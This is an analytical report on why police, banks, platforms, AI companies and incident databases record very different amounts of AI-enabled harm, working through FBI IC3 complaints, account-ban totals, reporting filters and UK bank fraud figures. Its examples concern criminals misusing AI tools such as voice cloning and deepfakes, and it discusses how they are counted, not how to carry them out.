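# Why different institutions see different amounts of AI-enabled harm

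## What is counted as AI-enabled harm, and who is placed to see it

AI-enabled harm is any harm in which someone used an AI system or an AI system took part, even if the harm would have happened without AI. Examples include a pensioner losing her savings to a caller with a cloned voice and an attacker breaking into a company's network with the help of a coding model. Nobody keeps a single register of such events. Police forces count complaints, banks count disputed payments, online platforms count the items they remove, and AI companies count the accounts they close. Researchers and volunteers maintain incident databases, which are public catalogues of AI-related harms compiled mostly from news reports.

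The resulting figures differ widely. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints with AI-related information for 2025. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first six months of 2026. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, found 9,001 distinct incidents in three public databases covering more than ten years. All three figures can be correct, because the organizations and researchers behind them counted different things and were placed to see very different things.

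### Four quantities under one name

In a hypothetical example, a small gang uses one account with a voice-cloning service to imitate people's grandchildren. It calls 400 households, and in each call the supposed grandchild has been arrested and needs bail money. Six households pay, but a good mimic with no software would have fooled four of them. The gang's AI harm could reasonably be counted as 400 attempted frauds, one misused account, six successful frauds, or the two frauds that succeeded only because of voice cloning.

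All 400 calls count as misuse, including the 394 that earned nothing, because misuse means deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, whether or not it succeeds. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish hazards (conditions in a system that could lead to harm), near misses (events that could have done harm but did not) and harm events. They use "incident" for both near misses and harm events. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-built catalogue, also includes events that did no harm. Its editors' definition, which Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, covers alleged harm and "near harm", and one early entry concerns self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights. The number of incidents is therefore not the number of people injured.

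The gang's use of its single account breaches the provider's rules. When the company bans the account, the ban is added to an enforcement count, the number of accounts banned or items removed, which depends on the company's effort as well as the amount of misuse. This count can be far higher or lower than the number of harms. If the gang had used fifty accounts, the same six thefts could have led to fifty bans. Many bans also have no connection with harm. Anthropic closes accounts for breaches of its usage policy, its terms of service, or its rules on which countries it serves, and it publishes one total for all of them. The 11.4 million may therefore include someone in an unsupported country who wanted help with a cover letter. Some bans are also mistakes. In the same half-year, users filed 398,000 appeals and the company overturned 42,000 bans.

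AI was used in six completed harms, and these are the "AI-enabled harm" in the strict sense. The misuse uplift, which is the harm that AI added compared with what the same people would have done without it, is two. Uplift cannot be counted from a list of cases, because it depends on a comparison with events that never took place. Many readers have this number in mind when they ask what AI is doing to crime, but they are often given one of the other three.

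### One scam in five sets of records

A retired teacher in one of the six households sends $9,000, and we can look for her in the files of everyone involved.

The voice-cloning company has half a minute of a young man's speech, which the gang took from a video he had posted, and the gang's typed script, in which he weeps and asks for bail. Its staff, or more likely its automatic filters, can judge whether this looks like fraud, but a screenwriter might submit much the same thing. The company has no record of a victim and cannot learn whether anyone heard the audio. If the gang had run a freely downloadable model on its own computer, there would be no provider and no record.

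The messaging platform that carried the call has an account, timestamps and perhaps a complaint from a household that hung up. If the platform uses end-to-end encryption for calls, its staff cannot hear the voice.

Her bank sees its real customer, using her usual phone and the right passcode, send money to a new payee. The payment looks like a present to a grandson. Bankers call this kind of fraud an authorised payment scam, meaning that the criminal persuades the real customer to send the money. If she rings the bank the next morning, it records a fraud case, but it classes the case as AI fraud only if somebody asks about the voice and she suspects that software produced it.

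The police have a complaint only if the victim files one, and most victims don't. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates AI-related losses at $6.3 billion by scaling up the FBI's figure of $893 million, using a 2017 US government survey in which about 14% of fraud victims reported to law enforcement. This reporting rate, the share of real cases that reach the institution counting them, is old and covers fraud in general. It also doesn't account for victims who file a complaint but don't mention AI. For "distress" calls that use a cloned voice, the FBI reports just over $5 million in claimed losses for 2025. That figure is presumably low because victims have less reason to report a cloned voice when the clone is more convincing.

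An incident database includes the teacher's case only if a newspaper reports it and a contributor or a piece of software then finds the article. Her loss would get local coverage at most. If the police catch the gang, the trial may make national news, and the database will then have one entry covering all six households.

The voice-cloning company knows that someone used AI, and the bank knows that its customer lost money, but only the gang knows both. Attribution, which means deciding that AI was involved in a given harm, requires both facts, and no reference number links the script in the company's file to the payment in the bank's.

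Wei and Heim similarly argue that when knowledge of incidents is spread across many parties, what a reporting system records depends on whom it collects reports from. They use aviation to show how well such a system can work. One study they cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States were reported to the federal aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports, as well as extra detail on another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. Bird strikes are easier to detect than scams, though, because they leave physical evidence and nobody tries to hide them.

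### The filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters in sequence. A harm has to pass all of them to become a record. The biases at the different stages, they write, "compound multiplicatively", and that can go into a formula:

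recorded count = true number × detection × attribution × recording × disclosure × capture × fit with the definition

Each term after the true number is a pass rate, the share of cases that pass a filter out of those that passed the previous one. The table shows how many of 10,000 harms remain after each filter. All its numbers are invented.

| Filter | What has to happen | Pass rate | Cases left | Cases left if attribution rises to 0.4 |
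|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI's part in it | 0.2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 0.2 | 100 | 200 |
| Capture | The database's editors or software pick up the report | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Fit with the definition | The report falls within the database's scope | 1.0 | 50 | 100 |

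None of the rates in the table is implausible, but together they mean that 10,000 harms produce only 50 records, or one in 200. Someone who has only those records cannot work out how many harms there were, since 500 harms with a combined pass rate of one in ten would also produce 50. In the last column, the attribution rate doubles, perhaps because a television programme has taught people what a cloned voice sounds like, or because a complaint form has added a question about AI. The database then holds 100 records instead of 50, although no more people have been harmed.

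Mengesha and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show that constant pass rates cancel when an analyst compares two years, so the trend is right even though both totals are far too low. However, the attribution rate is the least likely to stay constant while the public, the police and the press are all still learning to recognise AI. Reporting delays also distort the trend. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) corrects for the lag between an event and its report, which ranges from days to months. Without such a correction, counts for the most recent months are always too low.

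The pass rates also differ between kinds of harm, so a database can misrepresent the mix of harms as badly as it does the total. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the likeliest entries are sudden, dramatic, plainly AI-related events with an articulate English-speaking victim. Their example of an unlikely entry is a credit-scoring model outside the English-speaking world that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone having identified the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, has the same weakness in its data, because dependency on a chatbot or slow emotional damage rarely produces an event that anyone could report. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a database records one in 20 sudden harms and one in 10,000 slow ones. If there are 1,000 sudden harms and 100,000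 slow ones, it will hold 50 sudden cases and 10 slow ones, making sudden harm look five times as common as slow harm when it is a hundred times rarer.

Allmendinger and colleagues examined the 1,901 incidents for which they had US securities filings from the companies involved, both before and after the event, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%. This doesn't prove concealment, because securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and harm to a stranger often doesn't. But it means the public record depends almost entirely on outsiders. Counts in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), have a corresponding bias because they "track who publishes". One independent research site supplied the largest block of records, and companies with well-developed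 disclosure programmes become more visible than competitors that disclose less.

The last filter, whether a case fits the definition, can add cases as well as remove them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to group news articles within a four-day window. A story that resurfaces a month later may therefore be counted as a second incident, and some entries are general articles about a trend. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents listed in the monitor. Allmendinger and colleagues kept 6,129 from a later copy after checking each report for actual harm and a contribution by AI, grouping repeats, and merging incidents the two other databases already had.

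One entry can also represent many harms. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused many families of fraud. An editor can record the scandal as one incident or as one per family, and either is valid. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database about investment scams that used deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people). Using software, they estimated that these entries represented between 23 and 970,166 harms.

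Under these conditions, a database can offer a floor, since the true total cannot be lower than the number of separate cases on record. Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database with some double counting makes a reasonable floor, given how much goes unreported. They are probably right for most kinds of harm, but allegations, near misses and repeats have to come out of the count first. Even then, a floor of 23 is little help in judging whether the total is nearer a thousand or a million.

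### Exposure

Even if every filter let every harm through, the exact count would not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous or people are using it more. To tell the difference, an analyst also needs the exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as "the opportunity for harm to occur", such as the number of conversations, scam attempts or miles driven. The true number of harms is the exposure multiplied by the rate of harm per opportunity, and either factor can grow while the other shrinks.

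Driverless cars are the clearest case, because US law requires their operators to report crashes and the industry publishes its mileage. The federal road safety regulator's records include 537 relevant crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them involving property damage and not injury. Crashes nearly doubled, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven more than tripled, from about 57 million miles to about 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from roughly 9.4 to 5.4. The crash figures are reliable, though two companies may report the same crash. The mileage is less certain, because Mengesha and colleagues had to fill in the 2025 total from an industry association's yearly estimates and from milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, announced. An error large enough to reverse the result is possible but unlikely, since the true 2025 mileage would have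 to be not much more than half the estimate.

Few other AI harms have a denominator that good. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), so the 11.4 million of early 2026 is more than sixteen times the figure a year earlier. The rise could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection, or a crackdown on people who open accounts in bulk. The company's stated grounds for a ban also expanded, from only the usage policy in August 2025 to include the terms of service and the rules on supported countries by January 2026. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing how many accounts the company examined and why it closed the ones it did.

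Researchers who cannot measure exposure directly use a proxy. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses the number of "stars" that programmers have given to the main open-source deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, with older stars counting for less. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI models with an index of those models' use, and found that use was rising substantially faster. This is reassuring, but their incident index combines completed harms with thwarted misuse and allegations, so it is hard to say what exactly has become rarer per use.

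Deliberate harm is the hardest kind to count, because attackers "declare nothing", as Mengesha and colleagues put it, and failed attacks go unreported. The easy substitute for the number of scam attempts is the number of people a scammer could reach, which is about 249 million online adults in the United States. That number has barely changed since 2023, although scam attempts may have multiplied.

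Harm per call could also be a misleading measure, even if the gang handed over its call log. If the gang automates its calls next year, rings 4,000 households instead of 400, and gets money from twelve, harm per call falls from 1.5% to 0.3%. That would be an improvement by the standard that suits driverless cars, but twice as many people would have lost their savings. Dividing crashes by miles driven makes sense because people value the driving itself, and crashes are an unwelcome by-product. Scam calls have no such value, and if AI mainly helps criminals by making calls cheaper, dividing by the number of calls removes the effect that an analyst is looking for.

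## The FBI's first count of AI-related fraud complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Victims describe what happened to them in a web form, and almost 3,000 complaints arrive each day. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, was the first edition with a section on AI. It lists 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints for 2025 (2.2%) as AI-related. These account for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses (4.3%).

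The average loss in an AI-related complaint is about $40,000, against $20,700 for all complaints. Most of the gap arises because investment fraud, which averages about $118,500 per complaint, makes up almost a fifth of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. If losses in AI-related complaints matched the usual averages for investment fraud and for other crimes, their overall average would still be about $33,600, which accounts for two-thirds of the gap. Most of the rest arises because AI-related investment complaints average $145,000. Criminals who use AI may be stealing larger sums, but people who lose more may also write longer complaints and so be more likely to mention AI.

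| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9m | 2.4% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | 1.8% | $18.8m | 1.4% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3m | 4.8% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6m | 3.5% |
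| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1m | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| All types | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3m | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses, but that is a small part of the $8.65 billion that people reported losing to all investment fraud. The shares of complaints are lowest for phishing (messages that imitate a real company to obtain passwords or card details) and business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into wiring them money. Both rely heavily on written messages. The FBI warns that chatbots can quickly produce official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name, so the shares may be low only because AI-written text is hard to recognise.

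The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. IC3 gives every complaint exactly one crime type, so the breakdown should add up to all 22,364 AI-related complaints, but it adds up to 13,496. The missing 8,868 complaints account for about $95 million in losses. The number of AI-related complaints involving cryptocurrency also differs between sections, with 7,623 in the AI section and 8,712 in the cryptocurrency section. Perhaps FBI staff took the breakdown from an earlier or partial copy of the data. The missing complaints average less than $11,000 each, so few of them can be large investment losses, and they hardly affect the comparison of averages.

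### How a complaint comes to be "AI-related"

The FBI defines "AI Related" as "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)." The label is a descriptor, a tag for the tool or medium of a crime, and can be added only after a complaint has a crime type. IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the crime type and an adjusted loss. But the definition doesn't require anyone to establish that the criminal used AI, so in practice the person filling in the form makes that attribution.

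The FBI is not always careful to distinguish complaints that mention AI from fraud that used it. It describes the 22,364 complaints as "reporting AI-related information", which fits the definition, but a few lines later it refers to business email scams "involving AI". Its press announcement, which appears in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026), goes further and treats AI as the cause of the losses, describing it as "costing Americans nearly $893 million". Even where criminals did use AI, the figure covers everything the victims lost, not just the part that AI added.

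The share of complaints that mention AI also varies by age: it is 2.7% among people aged 17 or younger and 1.6% among those aged 60 or over. Younger people may be quicker to think of AI, but they also suffer different crimes. Minors most often report extortion, and someone threatened with a fabricated picture knows that it is fabricated, whereas an older investor who has spent weeks exchanging friendly messages with a supposed adviser does not know whether AI wrote them. Yet people aged 60 or over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, about 39% of the total.

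The FBI did not use the descriptor before 2025, so its figures cannot show a trend, although complaints about AI may well have multiplied. Yet Raza (2026) writes in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that IC3 complaints flagged for synthetic media have grown more than tenfold. Raza also puts the losses from such fraud "in the billions", more than the $893 million the FBI reports for AI of every kind.

### Missed cases, wrong guesses and false advertising

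According to the FBI, investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations, each different. Each victim sees only one of them, but an investigator who had them all might notice the pattern.

Investment losses totalled more than $8 billion, of which $632 million had a reported AI connection. The FBI argues that this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because it would be the same if criminals had used no AI in the rest of the fraud. Showing that victims are missing AI would require evidence from the criminals' side, such as seized computers or chat logs.

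Other complainants suspect AI when none was used. The FBI's guidance on fake job applicants describes people whose lip movements don't match their speech and whose coughs don't match the video. These mismatches can be signs of a deepfake, but a poor video connection can also cause them. As worded, the definition could also cover a victim who writes that a chatbot advised her to contact the FBI.

A third group of complaints mentions AI because the criminals claimed to use it. A fraudster can promise that an "AI trading bot" will double people's savings without using any AI, since the scheme needs only a website showing invented profits. The victim's complaint still meets the definition because it refers to AI, but the fraud isn't AI-enabled harm unless the fraudster also used a real AI system, perhaps to write the sales pitch.

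This kind of lure is common enough that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has taken action against it. The FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), describes deceptive claims about AI products as "more prevalent" and mentions cases against companies that exaggerated their AI's power or its ability to make customers money. In these cases AI is the product being sold, whether or not it works. In August 2025 the agency sued one such company, Air AI, over claims about business growth, earnings and refunds that the agency said had cost small businesses millions of dollars.

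Nobody has published the share of the 4,356 investment complaints in which AI was the lure. It could be large, because AI is an obvious thing to advertise to investors. These complaints could also make up much of the total losses, since investment fraud accounts for so much of the money.

SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the FBI's figure "a floor, not a ceiling" in a headline. Some of the complaints may involve no AI, so the figure isn't strictly a floor, but it is probably lower than the losses from scams in which criminals used AI. If half of the $632 million came from lures and wrong guesses, criminals would need to have used AI, unnoticed, in only about 4% of the remaining investment losses to make up the difference.

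The FBI has little reason to keep the number down. It doesn't reimburse victims, and it depends on the public to file complaints. A broad definition helps its investigators spot new schemes early, but is much less suitable for measuring how much fraud involves AI.

### Where voice-clone fraud goes

IC3 has no crime type for voice cloning. It sorts complaints by the story the criminal told, so the same technique appears in several categories. The retired teacher who paid bail for a supposed grandson would appear under confidence and romance fraud, which the FBI defines to include grandparent scams. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to order an accountant to pay an invoice, the complaint belongs under business email compromise, which also covers phone numbers and virtual meetings. Calls from fake officials count as government impersonation, and calls from fake kidnappers count as extortion.

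Before 2025, the FBI counted voice-clone fraud only under these categories. Raza points out that anyone looking for it in the statistics would have found, at most, a rise in business email compromise. The AI descriptor now identifies some of these cases, but only when the complainant mentions AI. It also doesn't distinguish a cloned voice from a chatbot-written email, so the 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise may include both.

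With so few complaints, a single theft can greatly change the total. Raza recounts the best-known case, in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million in 2024 after a video call where every other participant was fake. A loss of that size would equal more than four-fifths of the $30.3 million in AI-related business email losses for 2025. If an employee at another firm lost as much but never suspected a fake, the whole sum would be counted with the business email losses not linked to AI.

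### The Federal Trade Commission's data

The FTC runs a second large collection of complaints, the Consumer Sentinel Network. It received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with $15.9 billion in losses, and would be a useful check on the FBI's count if it recorded AI use. The fraud trends in the FTC testimony include figures for the type of fraud, the payment method and how the scammer made contact, such as the over $2 billion in reported losses to scams that began on social media, but no figure for AI. The FTC's *2024 Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book* (2025) sorts reports into 29 main categories based on the consumer's problem, so a scam that used a grandson's cloned voice and one that used a human impostor could be recorded identically.

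Sentinel would not be an independent check on the FBI's count even if its reports had an AI label, because the FBI's complaint center is one of its nearly 180 contributors. The FTC also referred almost 700 reports of large losses to the FBI in 2024 so that banks could try to freeze the money (FTC, 2025). Adding the two agencies' totals together would therefore count some victims twice.

### From 4,400 complaints to 1.24 million victims

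Mengesha and colleagues used the same IC3 report to estimate how many US residents lose money each year to investment scams that use deepfakes, and reached a far higher number than 22,364. About 4,400 investment complaints for 2025 mention AI, but they thought the true number was higher. They therefore used the roughly 62,000 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, often called "pig butchering", in which criminals build up a victim's trust over weeks before taking the money. Research on fraud victims suggested that only 4.8% complain to an authority or a Better Business Bureau (a private organization that handles complaints about companies). Each complaint would then represent about 20 victims, which gives 62,000 × 20 = 1.24 million victims.

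They rate their confidence in this result as low, note that nobody can tell how many of the complaints really involved deepfakes, and decline to say whether such scams are becoming more or less harmful per attempt. The calculation is still worth checking because its three steps vary widely in quality.

The most reliable part is the starting count of 61,559 complaints, with $7.2 billion in losses. Some people file more than once, so there are somewhat fewer complainants than complaints, but this could hardly change the result much.

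The second step assumes that all of these scams used AI, but there is little evidence for this. Mengesha and colleagues write that the FBI associates this type of fraud with synthetic media, but the FBI's description of cryptocurrency investment scams in the IC3 report doesn't mention AI. The FBI says there that criminal groups in Southeast Asia force trafficked people to contact victims by text, social media or dating app and steer them to fake trading platforms. The report's AI section does connect investment fraud with AI-written conversations, and it describes faked videos of celebrities and executives in "investment clubs". But the FBI counted only about 1,600 complaints about investment clubs in 2025.

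A better argument for the assumption is that criminals were already using AI to save time in many kinds of cyberattack by mid-2024, as Mengesha and colleagues note, and that a scam compound working in several languages would have obvious uses for a chatbot. Perhaps most such compounds do use one, which would support a high estimate of scams with some AI assistance. It would not show that the victims saw a deepfake, which was the original question, because a forced labourer might use a chatbot only to correct his English.

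The third step, multiplying by 20, is based on *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021), which analysed FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. Across the three surveys, just over 2% of victims had complained to a Better Business Bureau, 1.5% to local police or a local consumer agency, and less than 1% to any state or federal authority. These add up to the 4.8%. The surveys are old, but complaint rates barely changed over the twelve years, which is some reason to keep using them.

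The 62,000 complaints all went to one federal agency, so the closest match in the surveys is the rate of less than 1%, not the 4.8%. At that rate, each complaint would represent more than 100 victims, and the total would exceed 6 million.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Anderson found that complaint rates depend heavily on the type of fraud. About 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to an authority or a Better Business Bureau, but fewer than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did. People have more reason to complain about larger losses, and the average loss in the cryptocurrency complaints is about $117,000.

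Multiplying the $7.2 billion in reported losses by 20 gives about $145 billion, three-quarters of the FTC's highest estimate for all consumer fraud in 2024 ($195.9 billion). A multiplier of 100 would give more than $700 billion. Either people with large losses report them far more often than 4.8% of the time, or victims who don't report have usually lost much less. In the second case, there could still be a million victims, but the losses in the complaints would not be typical.

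Other analysts have corrected for unreported fraud very differently. The Consumer Federation of America's $6.3 billion estimate implies a multiplier of only about seven. The group also writes that AI-enabled fraud "added another" $6.3 billion to its $148.2 billion total for online crime. That is a mistake, because every AI-related complaint also has an ordinary crime type, so the total already includes its losses. The FTC's estimates of 2024 fraud losses among people aged 60 and over range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. Assumptions about unreported fraud can evidently change an estimate eightfold, even before anyone tries to work out how much of the fraud involved AI.

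The next table combines the two choices that matter.

| Complaints treated as involving AI | As reported | Multiplied by 7 | Multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment complaints that mention AI | 4,400 | 31,000 | 88,000 |
| All cryptocurrency investment complaints | 62,000 | 434,000 | 1.24 million |

The largest number is about 280 times the smallest, although both come from the same FBI report. Treating every cryptocurrency investment scam as an AI scam multiplies the count by 14, and correcting for unreported cases multiplies it by another 20. Survey evidence supports correcting for unreported cases, though the factor of 20 may be wrong, but there is no comparable evidence for the factor of 14. If a quarter of the cryptocurrency scams used AI, for example, the 1.24 million would fall to 310,000.

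More complaints would not show the true share involving AI, because the people who file them rarely know how the criminals worked. Payment providers might have better records of the fraud itself. In Anderson's surveys, about 12% of victims had complained to a bank, card company or other payment provider, two and a half times as many as had complained to an authority or a Better Business Bureau.

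## What banks can and cannot see of AI-enabled fraud

A bank knows the time, amount and destination of every payment a fraud victim makes, but rarely knows what persuaded the victim to pay. How much AI use it can see depends largely on the type of fraud. In an authorised payment scam, the real customer sends the money. In a fake-identity attack, a criminal tries to open an account under a stolen or invented name, and the bank receives the forgery itself.

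### Genuine customers and forged faces

When the retired teacher paid bail for her supposed grandson, her bank's security checks all correctly identified her as the customer. A bank may notice an unusually large sum or a customer who is on a call while she pays, but it would notice the same things if the caller had used his own voice instead of an AI-cloned one. The deception happens in a phone call, chat or advertisement on another company's service, so the bank usually has no recording or message to examine.

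Someone who opens an account online typically photographs an identity document and records a short video of their face. Software compares the two and looks for signs of tampering. A criminal can submit an AI-generated document, or feed a deepfake into the app in place of the camera's picture. The bank, or the company that runs its identity checks, then has the forgery on file and can examine it. NASCUS's *FinCEN Alert on Fraud Schemes Involving Deepfake Media Targeting Financial Institutions*, a summary of US Treasury guidance, lists warning signs that include a photo or video that detection software flags as a deepfake, and device data that doesn't match the customer's identity documents.

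Suppose a gang wants ten accounts for receiving stolen money and submits 300 applications with AI-generated faces. Identity-checking software rejects 290 and accepts ten. The company that sells the software can report 290 deepfake attacks, none of which cost anyone money. Its count leaves out the ten that worked, because the software classified those faces as real. The gang then uses cloned voices to persuade 500 people to pay into the ten accounts. The victims' banks record 500 authorised scams but not the use of AI.

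Counts of attempts can also include false alarms. Suppose 100 of a bank's 100,000 applications contain deepfakes, and its software catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine applicants. The software will raise about 590 alarms, of which about 500 are false. A software supplier that published the number of alarms without checking them would overstate the number of attacks almost sixfold. This problem arises whenever real deepfakes are rare among the applications.

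### The UK banks' record

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, is one of the most detailed national records of bank fraud. UK Finance's members recorded 248,070 authorised scams in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million. UK Finance sorts these cases by scam type, payment type and banking channel, and analyses a subset by where the scam began, but it has no category for the use of AI.

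AI appears only in a foreword by the report's commercial partners, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection software to banks. They write that criminals use AI to make impersonation scams more convincing and to get past identity checks. They recommend monitoring how customers behave online and pooling data between banks, both of which are services they sell. BioCatch reports that scam attempts at nine UK institutions rose by 62% in 2025, whereas UK Finance's count of authorised scams rose by 7%. Both figures can be right, because UK Finance counts a case only if somebody lost money, but neither measures how many scams used AI.

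UK Finance estimates that its members blocked £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. It gives no such figure for authorised scams. A bank knows when it has declined a stolen card, but it usually has no record when a customer hangs up on a scammer.

| Type of authorised scam | Losses in 2025 | Change in losses | Cases in 2025 | Change in cases |
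|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | £221.5m | +40% | 14,893 | +26% |
| Purchase | £118.1m | +20% | 175,809 | +5% |
| Advance fee | £58.4m | +65% | 24,080 | +38% |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | £55.5m | −18% | 6,016 | −23% |
| Invoice and mandate | £41.3m | −4% | 2,305 | −2% |
| Romance | £39.2m | +23% | 6,335 | +22% |
| Other impersonation | £36.9m | −1% | 18,435 | −7% |
| Impersonation of a chief executive ("CEO scam") | £5.6m | −53% | 197 | −29% |
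| All types | £576.4m | +19% | 248,070 | +7% |

Some of the falls came in the types of fraud where deepfakes ought to help criminals most. CEO scams cost British victims £5.6 million in 2025, less than a third of what Arup lost after a single fake video call. Losses from telephone banking fraud, which is unauthorised and so not in the table, fell by 53% to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to software that recognises customers by their voices, which a good voice clone might be expected to defeat. It also notes that fewer people now bank by phone. Losses from card accounts that criminals opened with stolen or fake documents fell by 17%.

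These falls show that AI had not overwhelmed the defences in those areas by the end of 2025, but not that criminals have stopped using it. That may have changed since then for identity fraud. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the UK's National Fraud Database received more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for that period, with identity fraud and account takeover behind the increase. Neither crime requires a deepfake, since a criminal may need only a stolen password or utility bill.

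AI may be contributing to the growth of investment and romance scams, which depend on long conversations that chatbots can supply cheaply. UK Finance has another explanation. Banks can check whether an account's name matches the one the customer typed, but this helps much less when the victim intends to pay the criminal than when a criminal has redirected a payment meant for someone else. Victims of investment and romance scams may also take years to realise they have been defrauded, so some of the cases recorded in 2025 began much earlier. The banks' figures can't separate these explanations.

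The share of scams that begin online is a poor proxy for AI use. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* treats the fact that two-thirds of authorised scams began online as a reflection of AI use. But that share fell from 78% in 2022 to 66% in 2025 and 58% in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). If it tracked AI use, the decline would mean that criminals have used less AI since ChatGPT came out.

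Banks often don't know whether a scam began with a phone call or an online advertisement, and finding out whether AI wrote the script is much harder. They rely on victims to say where a scam began, and UK Finance cannot check individual cases. Scams whose origin the banks couldn't establish made up 4% of losses in 2022 and 24% in 2025.

### Official counts that do mention AI

In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert describing a rise since 2023 in reports of suspected deepfakes, often involving forged identity documents (FinCEN, 2024). It asked banks to label such reports with the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" so that its staff could find them.

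FinCEN does not appear to have published how many reports carry the term. For scale, banks and other firms filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the fiscal year before the alert (FinCEN, 2025). A count would be useful but hard to interpret, because banks file these reports on suspicion, one report can describe many attempts, and staff will file more reports once an alert describes what to look for. Most of the reports counted would also involve forged faces and documents, because those are the deepfakes that banks can examine.

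In Britain, City of London Police say that fraud reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in the 2024–25 financial year to 956 in 2025–26, and that losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. British banks recorded more than 250 authorised scams for each of those 956 reports. The police also replaced their national reporting service in December 2025, partway through the second year. If the new service prompts victims to mention AI more often, some of the increase comes from that change.

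The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, publicised the same rise in November 2026. Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026) describes the 956 as investment fraud reports and gives the average victim's loss as £28,188. This can't be the average for the AI reports, because £9.6 million divided by 956 is about £10,000. It is much closer to the average for all investment fraud, which comes to about £25,400 in City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026).

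Banks also miss much of the investment fraud reported to the police, whether or not it involves AI. The police received 34,673 reports for 2025, with losses of £879.8 million, while UK Finance's members recorded 14,893 cases and losses of £221.5 million. Part of the gap is probably money that victims sent by card or through firms outside UK Finance's membership.

In an FCA survey, a third of UK adults said they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI. 62% thought they could identify an AI investment scam, but only 49% thought they could tell whether someone had altered a recording of a well-known person. The survey measured people's beliefs about advertisements, so it can't provide the count of frauds that the banks' records lack.

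### Surveys and forecasts from companies that sell protection

With so few official figures, journalists and conference speakers tend to quote surveys by companies that sell fraud protection. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells identity checks and fraud detection, surveyed 319 fraud and risk professionals at financial firms in the United States and Canada. *AI-assisted fraud costs US financial firms $5.47 per dollar lost* (Randall, 2026) reports the results. The $5.47 is what US firms say they spend or lose in total for each dollar of fraud of any kind, not just the AI-assisted fraud in the headline. The figure was $4.00 in 2021.

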